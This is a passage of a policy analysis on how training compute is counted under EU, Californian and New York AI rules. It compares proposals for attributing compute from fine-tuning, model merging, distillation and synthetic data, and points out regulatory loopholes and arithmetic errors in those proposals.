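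A strict regulator could argue that the guidelines are not binding and that the Act's presumption applies to any model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute. The one-third limit is only an indicator, so the Commission could find that taking a model past the threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk. A would reply that it had relied on the Commission's published interpretation, which presents the limit as protecting companies that build on existing models. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, says that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for modifications below one third. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

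A may not know the total. A developer that releases a model free of charge under an open-source licence does not have to document the model's training for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, unless it poses systemic risk. The base model in the example is below the threshold, so it would qualify for this exemption. The developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture, but A cannot estimate the compute from these alone. If A has no other way to estimate it, A counts as a provider under the fallback figure but still doesn't know whether the model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

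Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, says original developers should consider what terms on modification to add to their licences. A licence could, for example, require every company that modifies the model to pass on a running total of training compute to the next. This is harder for open-source models, because the Commission's exemption allows the licence to impose only limited conditions on use, modification and redistribution.

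### Later training under American state law

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act define a frontier model in the same words. Both the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) state that the compute total covers the original run as well as any computing that the developer later spends on fine-tuning an earlier foundation model, training it by reinforcement learning or materially changing it in some other way. Including reinforcement learning matters because developers can use a great deal of it after the original training run.

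SB 53's compute threshold clearly counts a developer's own later training. It may also count compute used by someone else, since the law does not specify who must have carried out the original run or developed the preceding model. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the threshold as cumulative over initial training and later modifications.

The duties, however, apply to frontier developers, and that definition is narrower. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and whose actual or planned use of computing power for that training reaches the threshold. On the most natural reading, the person must have used, or planned to use, that much themselves.

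If every amount in the example is multiplied by ten, the base model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and each modifier adds 2.9 × 10^25. A's training brings the total to 1.19 × 10^26, so A's version is arguably a frontier model. But A is not a frontier developer, because it used less than a third of the threshold amount, and neither is the base developer, which used, and meant to use, only 9 × 10^25. B and C are not frontier developers either, even though the final total is 1.77 × 10^26, so nobody has a frontier developer's duties for the final model.

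If a company "uses" all the compute that went into the weights it starts from, as one could argue, then a small firm that fine-tuned a very large open model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer, which is hardly what the legislatures intended. New York's law deals better with a planned chain, because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If the base developer and the three modifiers had agreed to divide the work, the state could treat them as one person and add up their compute. Companies that independently download each other's models would not count as such a group.

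California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer is covered, and whether developers can tell before training begins that they will be covered. Counting inherited compute would close the gap but do badly on both criteria unless each developer passed the figure on with the weights.

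#### What SB 1047 would have done

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a separate threshold for modifiers in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have been only a "covered model derivative".

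This would have made some modifiers responsible even if they did not know the original compute figure, as long as they knew that the model was covered. But fine-tuning would apparently not have counted if the starting model was below the threshold. In the tenfold example, the base model was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and is not covered, so the modifiers' work would not have brought it under the law. Even if the base model had been covered, each modifier's 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have fallen just short of creating a new covered model.

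### A 15% limit on combined fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They addressed the proposal to the US government while Executive Order 14110 was in force, because the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

No regulator could track every small change to a model. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. A model at the threshold of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million to train, so exceeding the limit on fine-tuning would cost about $15 million, which only large organisations can afford.

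The figure of 15% comes from a scaling law. Loss is a measure of a model's prediction error. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in the experiments behind Chinchilla, a language model that Hoffmann and colleagues described in 2022, the loss varied by about 1% through chance. They therefore take a fall of 2% as the smallest that shows a real improvement. They then assume that loss L depends on compute C in this way:

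L = k × C^(−0.15)

Here k is a constant. To lower the loss to 98% of its old value, compute must grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The calculation is correct, but the formula leaves out the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong about the next word. The Chinchilla scaling law includes this as a constant E:

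L = E + k × C^(−0.15)

Only the second term falls as compute grows. If that term makes up a share s of the total loss, it must fall by 0.02/s to lower the total by 2%, and compute must grow by a factor of

(1 − 0.02/s)^(−1/0.15)

The table shows how strongly the result depends on s. The last two rows use the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, including E = 1.69.

| Case | Share of the loss that training can remove | Extra compute for a 2% lower loss |
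|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos' assumption | 100% | 14% |
| Illustration | 50% | 31% |
| Illustration | 25% | 74% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 13% | About 210% |
| A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | About 810% |

The 15% figure is therefore too low. For Chinchilla, 15% more compute would lower the loss by only about 0.26%, far less than the 1% by which loss varies by chance. A modifier usually adds training data but not parameters. Accounting for this still gives about 160% more compute for Chinchilla, instead of 14%. The estimate for the larger model is rougher because it applies a formula fitted to much smaller models and older data.

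By the same standard, the Commission's limit of one third is also too low, since a third more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about half a per cent. But modifications that less than triple a model's compute can still deserve regulators' attention, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A small amount of well-chosen training can greatly improve a particular ability while barely changing that average. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a training method that drastically improved results on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The 15% limit is better understood as a practical cut-off than as the point where new capabilities begin.

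The more valuable part of the proposal is that it adds up fine-tuning compute across successive modifiers. Under an aggregate limit, uncounted fine-tuning cannot exceed 15% of the original compute, so a model that used it to stay just below the EU's main threshold could have a true total of at most 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The one-third rule sets no such maximum because each new modifier starts from zero. Under the aggregate limit, A's training in the example counts immediately because it equals 32% of the base model's compute. If ten modifiers each added 4%, the fourth would pass the limit.

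The proposal does not make clear whether the aggregate includes fine-tuning by different companies, or which of them would have to report it. One of its examples is also hard to follow. Pistillo and Villalobos write that, with a 15% limit, models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered by the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But another 15% would bring such a model to only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A 15% increase takes a model past the threshold only if it started with at least 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

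### Judging a new model by its behaviour

Regulators could also test directly how much a model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. Both fit the purpose of the Commission's rule, which uses compute only as a sign of significant change.

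The method they prefer is to measure the levels of four broad cognitive capabilities before and after the modification, then add up the differences:

d = |Co,1 − Ca,1| + |Co,2 − Ca,2| + |Co,3 − Ca,3| + |Co,4 − Ca,4|

Co,1 is the original model's level on the first capability, Ca,1 the altered model's, and so on. If d exceeds a set limit, the altered model counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because it adds up over successive changes, provided that no change undoes an earlier one. Suppose A raises one capability by 0.3, B raises another by 0.4, and C raises the first again by 0.3. The distance from the base model to C's model is then 1.0, the sum of the distances for the three steps. With a limit of 0.5, C's model would count as new relative to the base model, even though no single step exceeds the limit.

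The measure produces that result only if the regulator compares C's model with the base model, not with B's, so the regulator must still decide which model is the original. But the measure makes the comparison much easier, because the regulator needs copies of the two models and does not have to know who did the training in between or how much compute each company used. The measure would also correctly show a smaller difference if B had reversed A's change, whereas a compute total would keep growing.

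The other method compares the two models' answers to individual test questions. Two models can have the same overall score but get different questions right, and this method would notice. It uses a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the method less suitable for general-purpose models. That sensitivity could be useful to a regulator worried about one field, such as biology, because a modification that greatly improved a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses might barely change its broad capability profile.

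Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit for either method, because they see this as a policy choice that also requires data on real modifications. They suggest that researchers fine-tune many models by varying amounts and check whether compute, cost or the amount of data predicts the change in behaviour. Until someone does this, nobody knows how well the one-third rule tracks the changes it is meant to detect. Behavioural tests also require a finished model, so they cannot support an early notice. They show only whether a model is new, which does not mean that it poses systemic risk, a question the study does not address.

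### Releasing a half-trained model and resuming from it

Some proposals would exclude compute that a developer obtained from others for free. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend counting all compute that a developer runs or pays for, including the training of a teacher model for distillation, but not the compute behind openly available resources. They argue that records of how others made open models and data sets are often unreliable. Anyone can also download an open model, so its capabilities are available without effort.

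This exclusion would create a loophole. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, release the weights openly and then resume training from its own release with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the developer would report only the second half.

Casper and colleagues suggest a look-back period to address this problem. A developer that openly released a resource shortly before starting work on the new model, for example within the previous six months, would still have to count the compute used to produce that resource. They also define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that two partners could not avoid counting compute by passing an open checkpoint back and forth.

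The look-back would stop a developer from resuming at once, but the developer could wait seven months. It would lose some of its advantage as algorithms improved in the meantime. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after six months a rival could match the released model with about 58% of the compute. The developer would still keep more than half of its advantage, and it could use its chips for other models while it waits. It could also dispute when development started by calling the second half a new project.

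A rule that a developer must always count the compute used to train its own releases seems better. The main practical reason for excluding open models is that their records are poor, but a developer should know how much compute it used on its own model, however long ago. EU law already works this way, since the Commission's counting rules make no exception for weights the provider has released openly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also count a developer's own original run together with its later training, without a time limit.

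The exclusion is harder to judge when the models come from unrelated companies. If A, B and C all release their weights openly and have no formal agreement, each would report only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues could fairly answer that C added only a little to what anyone could already download, but the same was true of A and B. By the end of the chain, the freely available model has nearly twice the compute of the base model, though no company had to count more than its own share.

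## Distillation and synthetic data

A developer can also pass on what a model has learned without passing on its weights. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher), which is usually larger or stronger. When a developer modifies someone else's checkpoint, an inspector can in principle trace the weights back to the original run. A distilled student can instead start from random weights, so the record of its training can be complete and accurate without including any of the compute used to train the teacher.

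### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest method is to train the student on text that the teacher generates, such as answers, explanations or whole documents. The student trains on this text, a form of synthetic data, as it would on text written by people. Anyone who can prompt the teacher can use this method.

A developer with fuller access can use the teacher's probabilities instead. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, while ordinary text contains only the one that did. If a sentence reads "She poured the tea", ordinary training teaches the student to predict "tea" after the first three words. A teacher might give "tea" 50%, "coffee" 25% and "water" 15%, so the student also learns that the other two were plausible. Training minimises

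L = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. In ordinary training, p(v) is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others. The teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, give the student more information per token. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that with a strong teacher the student can gain more capability per FLOP of its own training.

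In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher supplies probabilities for it, which lets the student learn from its own mistakes.

### Three separate costs

Erben and colleagues separate the compute behind synthetic data into the compute used to train the teacher, run it to produce the data, and train the student. Running a model takes only forward passes, so each token needs a third as much compute as in training.

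Suppose a developer has its own teacher model, the same size as Llama 3.1 405B and trained on the same amount of text. The developer has the teacher generate 8 trillion tokens, keeps the best 2 trillion, and trains a 20-billion-parameter student on them.

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) | 6.5 × 10^24 |
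| Training the student | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^23 |

The total is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student's own training makes up about half a per cent of it. A regulator who had only the record of that training would place the student at less than a fortieth of the EU's main threshold.

Producing the data takes 27 times as much compute as training on it, because the teacher is about 20 times larger than the student and writes four tokens for each one the developer keeps. The gap was even larger for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned from games against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11.

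The compute needed to run the teacher therefore depends heavily on the share of data that the developer discards. If the developer in the example kept one token in ten, running the teacher would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead used soft labels on existing text, the teacher would only have to process the 2 trillion tokens once, which would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How much distillation saves

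Most of the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collected come from models that are now old. DistilBERT and TinyBERT, both from 2019, were 40% and 7.5 times smaller than their teacher, Google's language model BERT, and each kept about 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests. In 2023, Microsoft's Orca learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In kickstarting, a related method from 2018, a game-playing program with several teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reusing models this way can cut compute by up to ten times.

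That figure is an upper limit, and parts of the argument for it are weak. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters needs a tenth of the compute only if both train on the same number of tokens. The student may also be less capable than the teacher, so it is fairer to compare it with an ordinary model of the same quality. Pistillo and Villalobos include one such comparison, from a 2023 study in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

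Reports from 2025 describe larger savings in a narrower setting, where the student has already finished its general training and the teacher adds reasoning skills. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. The *DeepSeek-R1* report gives a score of 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition for one with 32 billion parameters, compared with 47.0% for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, from Alibaba, compares the two methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and brought the model to 67.6% on the same competition, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 chip-hours, not counting the teacher's training, and brought it to 74.4%.

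This kind of distillation barely changes a compute total. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass took another 8 × 10^20. Training the student's base model had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so counting both distillation steps in full would raise the student's total by about 0.03%, or somewhat more if DeepSeek discarded many examples.

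### When distillation saves compute overall

A saving for the student need not be a saving for the developer. Suppose that the teacher already exists and that an ordinary model would need k times the student's training compute to become equally good. Let NT be the teacher's parameters, NS the student's, D the number of tokens the student trains on, and a the share of the teacher's tokens that the developer keeps. Distillation takes less compute if

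6 × NS × D + 2 × NT × D/a < k × 6 × NS × D

which simplifies to

k > 1 + NT/(3 × a × NS)

In the example, NT/NS is about 20. Soft labels are all kept, so a is 1 and k must exceed 7.8. If the teacher generates text and the developer keeps a quarter of it, k must exceed 28. A 2.5-fold saving would be far too small in either case. It would be enough for soft labels only if the teacher had less than 4.5 times as many parameters as the student.

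The inequality is stricter than many real cases require. A developer can use the same data to train several students, which divides the compute spent generating it among them, and there may be too little good human text to train a student the ordinary way. Small models also improve very slowly after a certain point, so k can be very large. Still, the inequality explains why a model with very little recorded training compute can come from a project that used a lot of it.

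The broadest measurements come from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which fits a formula for the student's error to experiments with many sizes of teacher and student. If a suitable teacher already exists, or if the compute used to train one can be spread across many students, distillation outperforms ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. If the developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally better. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student when the difference in ability between them is too large.

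A developer that trained a teacher only to make one student's training total look small would thus usually waste compute. Large developers have less reason to avoid distillation, since they train big models anyway and sell smaller ones alongside them. Distillation is a normal part of their business, and it also gives the smaller models low training totals.

### What EU law counts

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards cumulative compute, but does not mention distillation. The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines covers both. If synthetic data is not public, a developer must count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for data it discarded. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for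 all 100. The compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation is not counted.

In the example, the developer counts the second and third amounts of compute, which total 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student is therefore below 10^25, although it learned everything from a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept less than about one token in six, generating the data would be enough to put the student over the threshold. A more selective developer can therefore have duties that a less selective one avoids, even if their students are the same size and train on the same number of tokens. This seems defensible, since better data usually makes a better model.

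The law firm DLA Piper writes that developers who distil or quantise a model must take into account the compute used to create the original. This is probably right for quantised models, which store the original weights at lower precision, because the guidelines count the compute behind any weights that a developer builds into a model, but the annex states the opposite for distillation.

The annex treats weights and outputs differently, which can produce odd results. DistilBERT, for example, started with some of BERT's layers and was then trained by distillation from BERT. A large model made this way would inherit the compute used to train those layers, while one with the same architecture and teacher but random starting weights would inherit none.

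The guidelines list distillation as a technique that blurs the line between one model and the next, and they treat everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as development of the same model. A student made quickly from the provider's own frontier model could therefore count as a version of that model and be subject to the same duties, whatever its own compute total. A student with a large pre-training run of its own would be a new model. Two trillion tokens would probably count as a large run, but the guidelines set no minimum.

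Another exception covers public synthetic data, because the Commission reasons that such data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet. That is sensible when someone else published the data, but a developer can identify data it generated itself. In the version where the developer keeps one token in ten, releasing the data openly would reduce the student's total from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to 2.4 × 10^23. The proposal to exclude openly released weights has the same weakness, and the same remedy would work here. A developer should always count the compute used to generate its own data.

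In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission recognised that a developer who buys data, or generates it with another company's model, may not know how much compute the data took to produce or how many samples the seller rejected. It proposed to accept reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method. The final annex has no special provision for this case, only the general allowance for an error of 30%.

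### Three other proposals

Erben and colleagues would count less compute than the Commission does. They would leave out the compute used to generate data that other models could reuse, because they see such data as a resource like any other data set. This has the practical advantage of treating a company that makes its own data the same as one that buys it. But when a frozen teacher supplies soft labels, they would count the teacher's forward passes because, they argue, this signal depends on the student.

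That distinction fits on-policy distillation, because the teacher responds to text that only this student wrote, but it fits ordinary soft labels less well. A developer can store a teacher's probabilities for a fixed set of texts and use them for any number of students with the same vocabulary, so they are about as reusable as written answers. Erben and colleagues list distillation as an unsolved accounting problem and acknowledge that leaving out synthetic data is in some tension with recital 111.

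Casper and colleagues would count all three uses of compute, unless the teacher is an open model that the developer obtained for free. They call the alternative the "distillation loophole" and give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1, from which V3 partly learned. But simply adding the two models' totals would count V3's base model twice, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on it.

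The table applies these rules to the example, in units of 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the data is private and that the student counts as a new model.

| Rule or proposal | Student learns from text the teacher wrote | Student learns from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, on the most natural reading | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Erben and colleagues | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| European Commission | 6.7 | 1.9 |
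| Casper and colleagues | 45 | 40 |

The figures for one student differ by a factor of nearly 190, far more than any error in measuring compute. Only the proposal from Casper and colleagues puts the student above 10^25. The Commission's figure for soft labels is less certain than the others because the annex does not say whether probabilities are synthetic data. The compute used to generate them probably counts anyway under the annex's general rule, which includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

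Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to change which models are covered without changing how compute is counted. The first would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. The second would lower the threshold for students by the factor that distillation saves. If distillation cut compute tenfold, the American threshold for students would fall to 10^25 FLOP and the EU's to 10^24. The first option would cover the student in the example, but the second would not, because the student's own training took only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

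If the compute saving is closer to 2.5 times, the lower thresholds should be 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^24. Any fixed discount is hard to defend, because the saving depends on the teacher, the student and the skill the developer wants to transfer. For reasoning skills added at the end of training, the discount might have to be much larger than tenfold.

### New York's clause on distilled models

Of the three jurisdictions, only New York has included distillation in its definition of a covered model. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, if their own compute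 cost exceeded $5 million.

At Pistillo and Villalobos' estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations. If the teacher in the example had been large enough to qualify but no more expensive to run, training the student would have cost about $240,000 and generating its data about $6.5 million. The clause would then have applied only if the cost of running the teacher counted as part of the student's training cost. The clause also required the teacher to meet the main definition, so a student that learned from another student would not have been covered.

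The clause would mainly have affected large developers that distilled their own models or a rival's. The original duties applied only to large developers, which Hunton describes as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) criticised the clause as a trap for start-ups, giving the example of a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and must then write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A company with that much capital could hardly have spent $100 million on computing.

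The March 2026 amendment removed the clause, along with the $100 million cost condition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes this as part of a general alignment with California's law, which has never had a distillation clause. Governor Hochul had signed the original act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that she and legislative leaders used the Californian act as their framework. Neither account gives a reason specific to distillation, so it is unclear whether anyone objected to the clause or whether it was simply dropped with the rest of the old text.

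The definition that New York now shares with California counts material modifications to an earlier model, but a student with its own weights is not obviously a modification of its teacher. A regulator could argue that the definition allows data generation to be counted too, because it lists what the total must include but does not say the list is complete. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's new oversight office can also impose further reporting requirements. The office might use this power to ask developers, at least those already covered, which teachers their models learned from.

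### Should a student inherit its teacher's total?

The case for full attribution is that developers could otherwise use distillation to evade the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold and never releases. The developer sells only the students, each below the threshold. The students' training records are genuine, and no product on the market leads a regulator to the large run.

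This route avoids fewer rules now than when they wrote. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has duties even if it uses the model only internally. Large developers must, for instance, report on the catastrophic risks of internal use, by default every three months. In the EU, recital 97 exempts internal use only where it is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and training a student for sale looks essential. Inspectors then need to detect the hidden teacher's undeclared training run, which they can attempt with cloud records or chip logs, and the students' compute totals matter less.

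Full attribution also makes the total a poor guide to what a student can do. Training a one-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens generated by the teacher in the example takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. With the teacher's compute added, the student would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law, although it might be weaker than many ordinary models far below the threshold. If the developer made fifty such students, their totals would add up to about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times what the developer used to train the teacher, because the teacher's compute would be counted once for each student.

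It is also hard to say where inheritance should stop. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably tell which parts of a data set a model wrote, or which model wrote them. One data set they mention, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, and many of those models' developers have not disclosed their compute. Because the internet now contains so much AI-written text, a strict rule would count some of the compute from almost every older model toward almost every new one.

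Attributing none of the teacher's compute to the student is simpler, but it makes the student's total too low. Epoch AI's point about capability per FLOP implies that two models with equal totals can differ considerably in capability if only one had a strong teacher. The right figure for predicting capability would be what Pistillo and Villalobos call adjusted compute, the amount needed to train an equally good model from scratch. With a saving of 2.5 times, the student in the example would have 6 × 10^23 FLOP of adjusted compute, and with a saving of ten times, 2.4 × 10^24. Both are well below 10^25, so it may be reasonable to exempt a student this small from the presumption of systemic risk. But a developer can measure the saving only by training a comparable model without a teacher, which nobody will do for a large model just to report its compute.

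The Commission's compromise of counting the compute used to run the teacher, but not to train it, is therefore a reasonable accounting rule, because that compute is specific to the data and a developer with its own teacher has the records. However, it is a weak measure of what the student learned. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took negligible compute to generate and made a large difference. A regulator would learn more from the teacher's name, reported alongside the compute total, than from the few FLOP its answers add.

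### Distillation by outsiders

This is harder when the teacher belongs to another company. The teacher's provider records the questions and answers, the accounts that paid for them and the compute they used, but it does not know which answers were used to train a student or how much training followed. The student's developer knows both, but usually not the teacher's size or training compute. Hardware records do not supply the missing information, because the teacher runs on chips that the student's developer never controls. Erben and colleagues list closed models offered through an online service as a limitation of measuring compute from hardware.

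Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. If a company accuses a rival of distilling its model, compute records could not show how much of the student's ability came from the teacher, even if both companies published them. The DeepSeek and Qwen results make it plausible that distillation has a large effect on reasoning skills, but those companies distilled their own models and had better access to the teacher than an outsider has.

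The EU's rule on private synthetic data does not depend on who owns the teacher, so an outsider that offers its student in the EU should count the teacher's forward passes toward the compute threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating this compute from the price paid for the queries and the market value of compute. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $5 million of queries corresponds to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because the price includes the provider's profit and chips work less efficiently when they generate text. The payment is easier to audit than the compute, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want a separate threshold for cost.

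A regulator could also investigate any model whose results are unusually good for its declared compute, as Erben and colleagues propose. A heavily distilled model should stand out in this way, but so would a model with better data or a better training method. Unusually good results can justify questioning the developer, but they cannot identify the teacher model.

If the regulator learns which model was the teacher, it may not need exact compute figures. Under Pistillo and Villalobos' option of covering every student of a teacher above the threshold, it only has to know whether the teacher is above the threshold, and the AI Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. Proving that a particular student learned from a particular teacher would require matching the teacher's provider's logs of answers with the student's training data. The AI Office can request documents from both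 companies if both offer models in the EU, but it has no such power over a developer that stays out of the EU market.

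## Adding up the compute of a model lineage

A student model's teacher may have started from another company's weights, and a developer may later merge the student with a different model. Each of these steps adds compute that the total could include. To calculate the total, a regulator needs to know how the models are connected and which connections make one model's compute count toward the next model's total.

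### Drawing the lineage

A model lineage consists of a model and the earlier models whose weights or outputs went into it. It can be drawn as a graph of points joined by arrows. Each point is a saved set of weights, labelled with the compute its developer used to produce it from the models before it. An arrow runs from an earlier model to a later one that started from its weights, merged them with another model's, or trained on its outputs. The arrows only run forward in time, so following them backwards eventually leads to models that started from random weights.

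*GLiDE* (2026) documents a real lineage of this kind. Its developers trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to reason. They then changed its architecture and distilled the reasoning model's behaviour into the altered model. Next, they ran five short rounds of training, and after each round they averaged the new weights with those from the start of the round. They trained two final versions from the last of these checkpoints, which differ from each other only by chance.

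The averaging shows how adding up the totals of a model's parents can count the same compute more than once. Let T be the compute used to train the checkpoint before the five rounds, and u the compute used in each round. In the first round, the averaged model has two parents, one with total T and one with total T + u. Adding the parents' totals gives 2T + u after one round and 32T + 31u after five, although the developers used only T + 5u. If T were 5 × 10^24 FLOP and u were 10^22 FLOP, this method would give 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the American threshold. The true total would be 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold.

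To avoid this, a developer can list all of a model's ancestors, delete duplicates and add up what remains:

C(M) = Σ c(v), for every v in A(M)

Here c(v) is the compute used to produce model v from its immediate predecessors, and A(M) is the set containing M and all its ancestors. Because A(M) is a set, each ancestor counts only once, even if M descends from it by several routes.

An attribution rule must still specify which arrows count, whether the total includes abandoned experiments, and who must report it. The choice of arrows matters even for *GLiDE*, because the later model inherited the reasoning checkpoint's weights and also used the checkpoint as a teacher. The European Commission includes the compute used to produce inherited weights but excludes the compute used to train a teacher, so the checkpoint's compute counts only because the later model inherited its weights.

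### Four sets of rules

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines has the broadest starting point of the three official or industry texts, which is that a developer should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to produce private synthetic data and any weights that the developer inherits, merges or averages.

A developer need not count the training of teacher models or auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It also need not count the recomputation of activations, the intermediate results of a training step, which developers sometimes calculate twice to save memory. All other operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, and the developer must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A shared base presumably counts only once,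 because compute "used" can hardly include the same operation twice, but the annex does not state this.

Some of these exclusions matter more now. Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning.

Erben and colleagues propose three rules. By default, a developer counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. When it is unsure about a technique, it counts the compute if the technique either updates those parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The developer then takes the geometric mean of its hardware-based and model-based estimates. It can skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator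 asks about them.

The study applies these rules to Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. The answers and grades could be used to train any model, so the compute used to produce them does not count. A step in which an earlier version of Tülu calculated probabilities for the answers does count, because those probabilities are useful only for Tülu. That step and the preference training together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the model's original training, but the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The 20% rule would let a developer ignore this whole stage, so Erben and colleagues want regulators to be able to ask about techniques that use little compute but have large effects.

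The study has a small inconsistency in its method for combining estimates. The main text recommends the geometric mean, but the annex says harmonic mean. For two estimates a and b, these are

geometric mean = √(a × b)

harmonic mean = 2ab/(a + b)

The results are usually close, but they can fall on different sides of a threshold. If one estimate is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 9.92 × 10^24. The geometric mean is probably intended, because the main text explains why it uses that mean and the annex gives no reason for using the harmonic mean.

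In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Like the Commission, the brief would count operations of every precision equally and leave out recomputation. It also leaves out discarded branches, and it accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Independently trained models that developers combine count as one model only if the developers also train the combination. A chatbot and a separate safety filter, for instance, remain two models with two totals. The brief does not mention teacher models or synthetic data.

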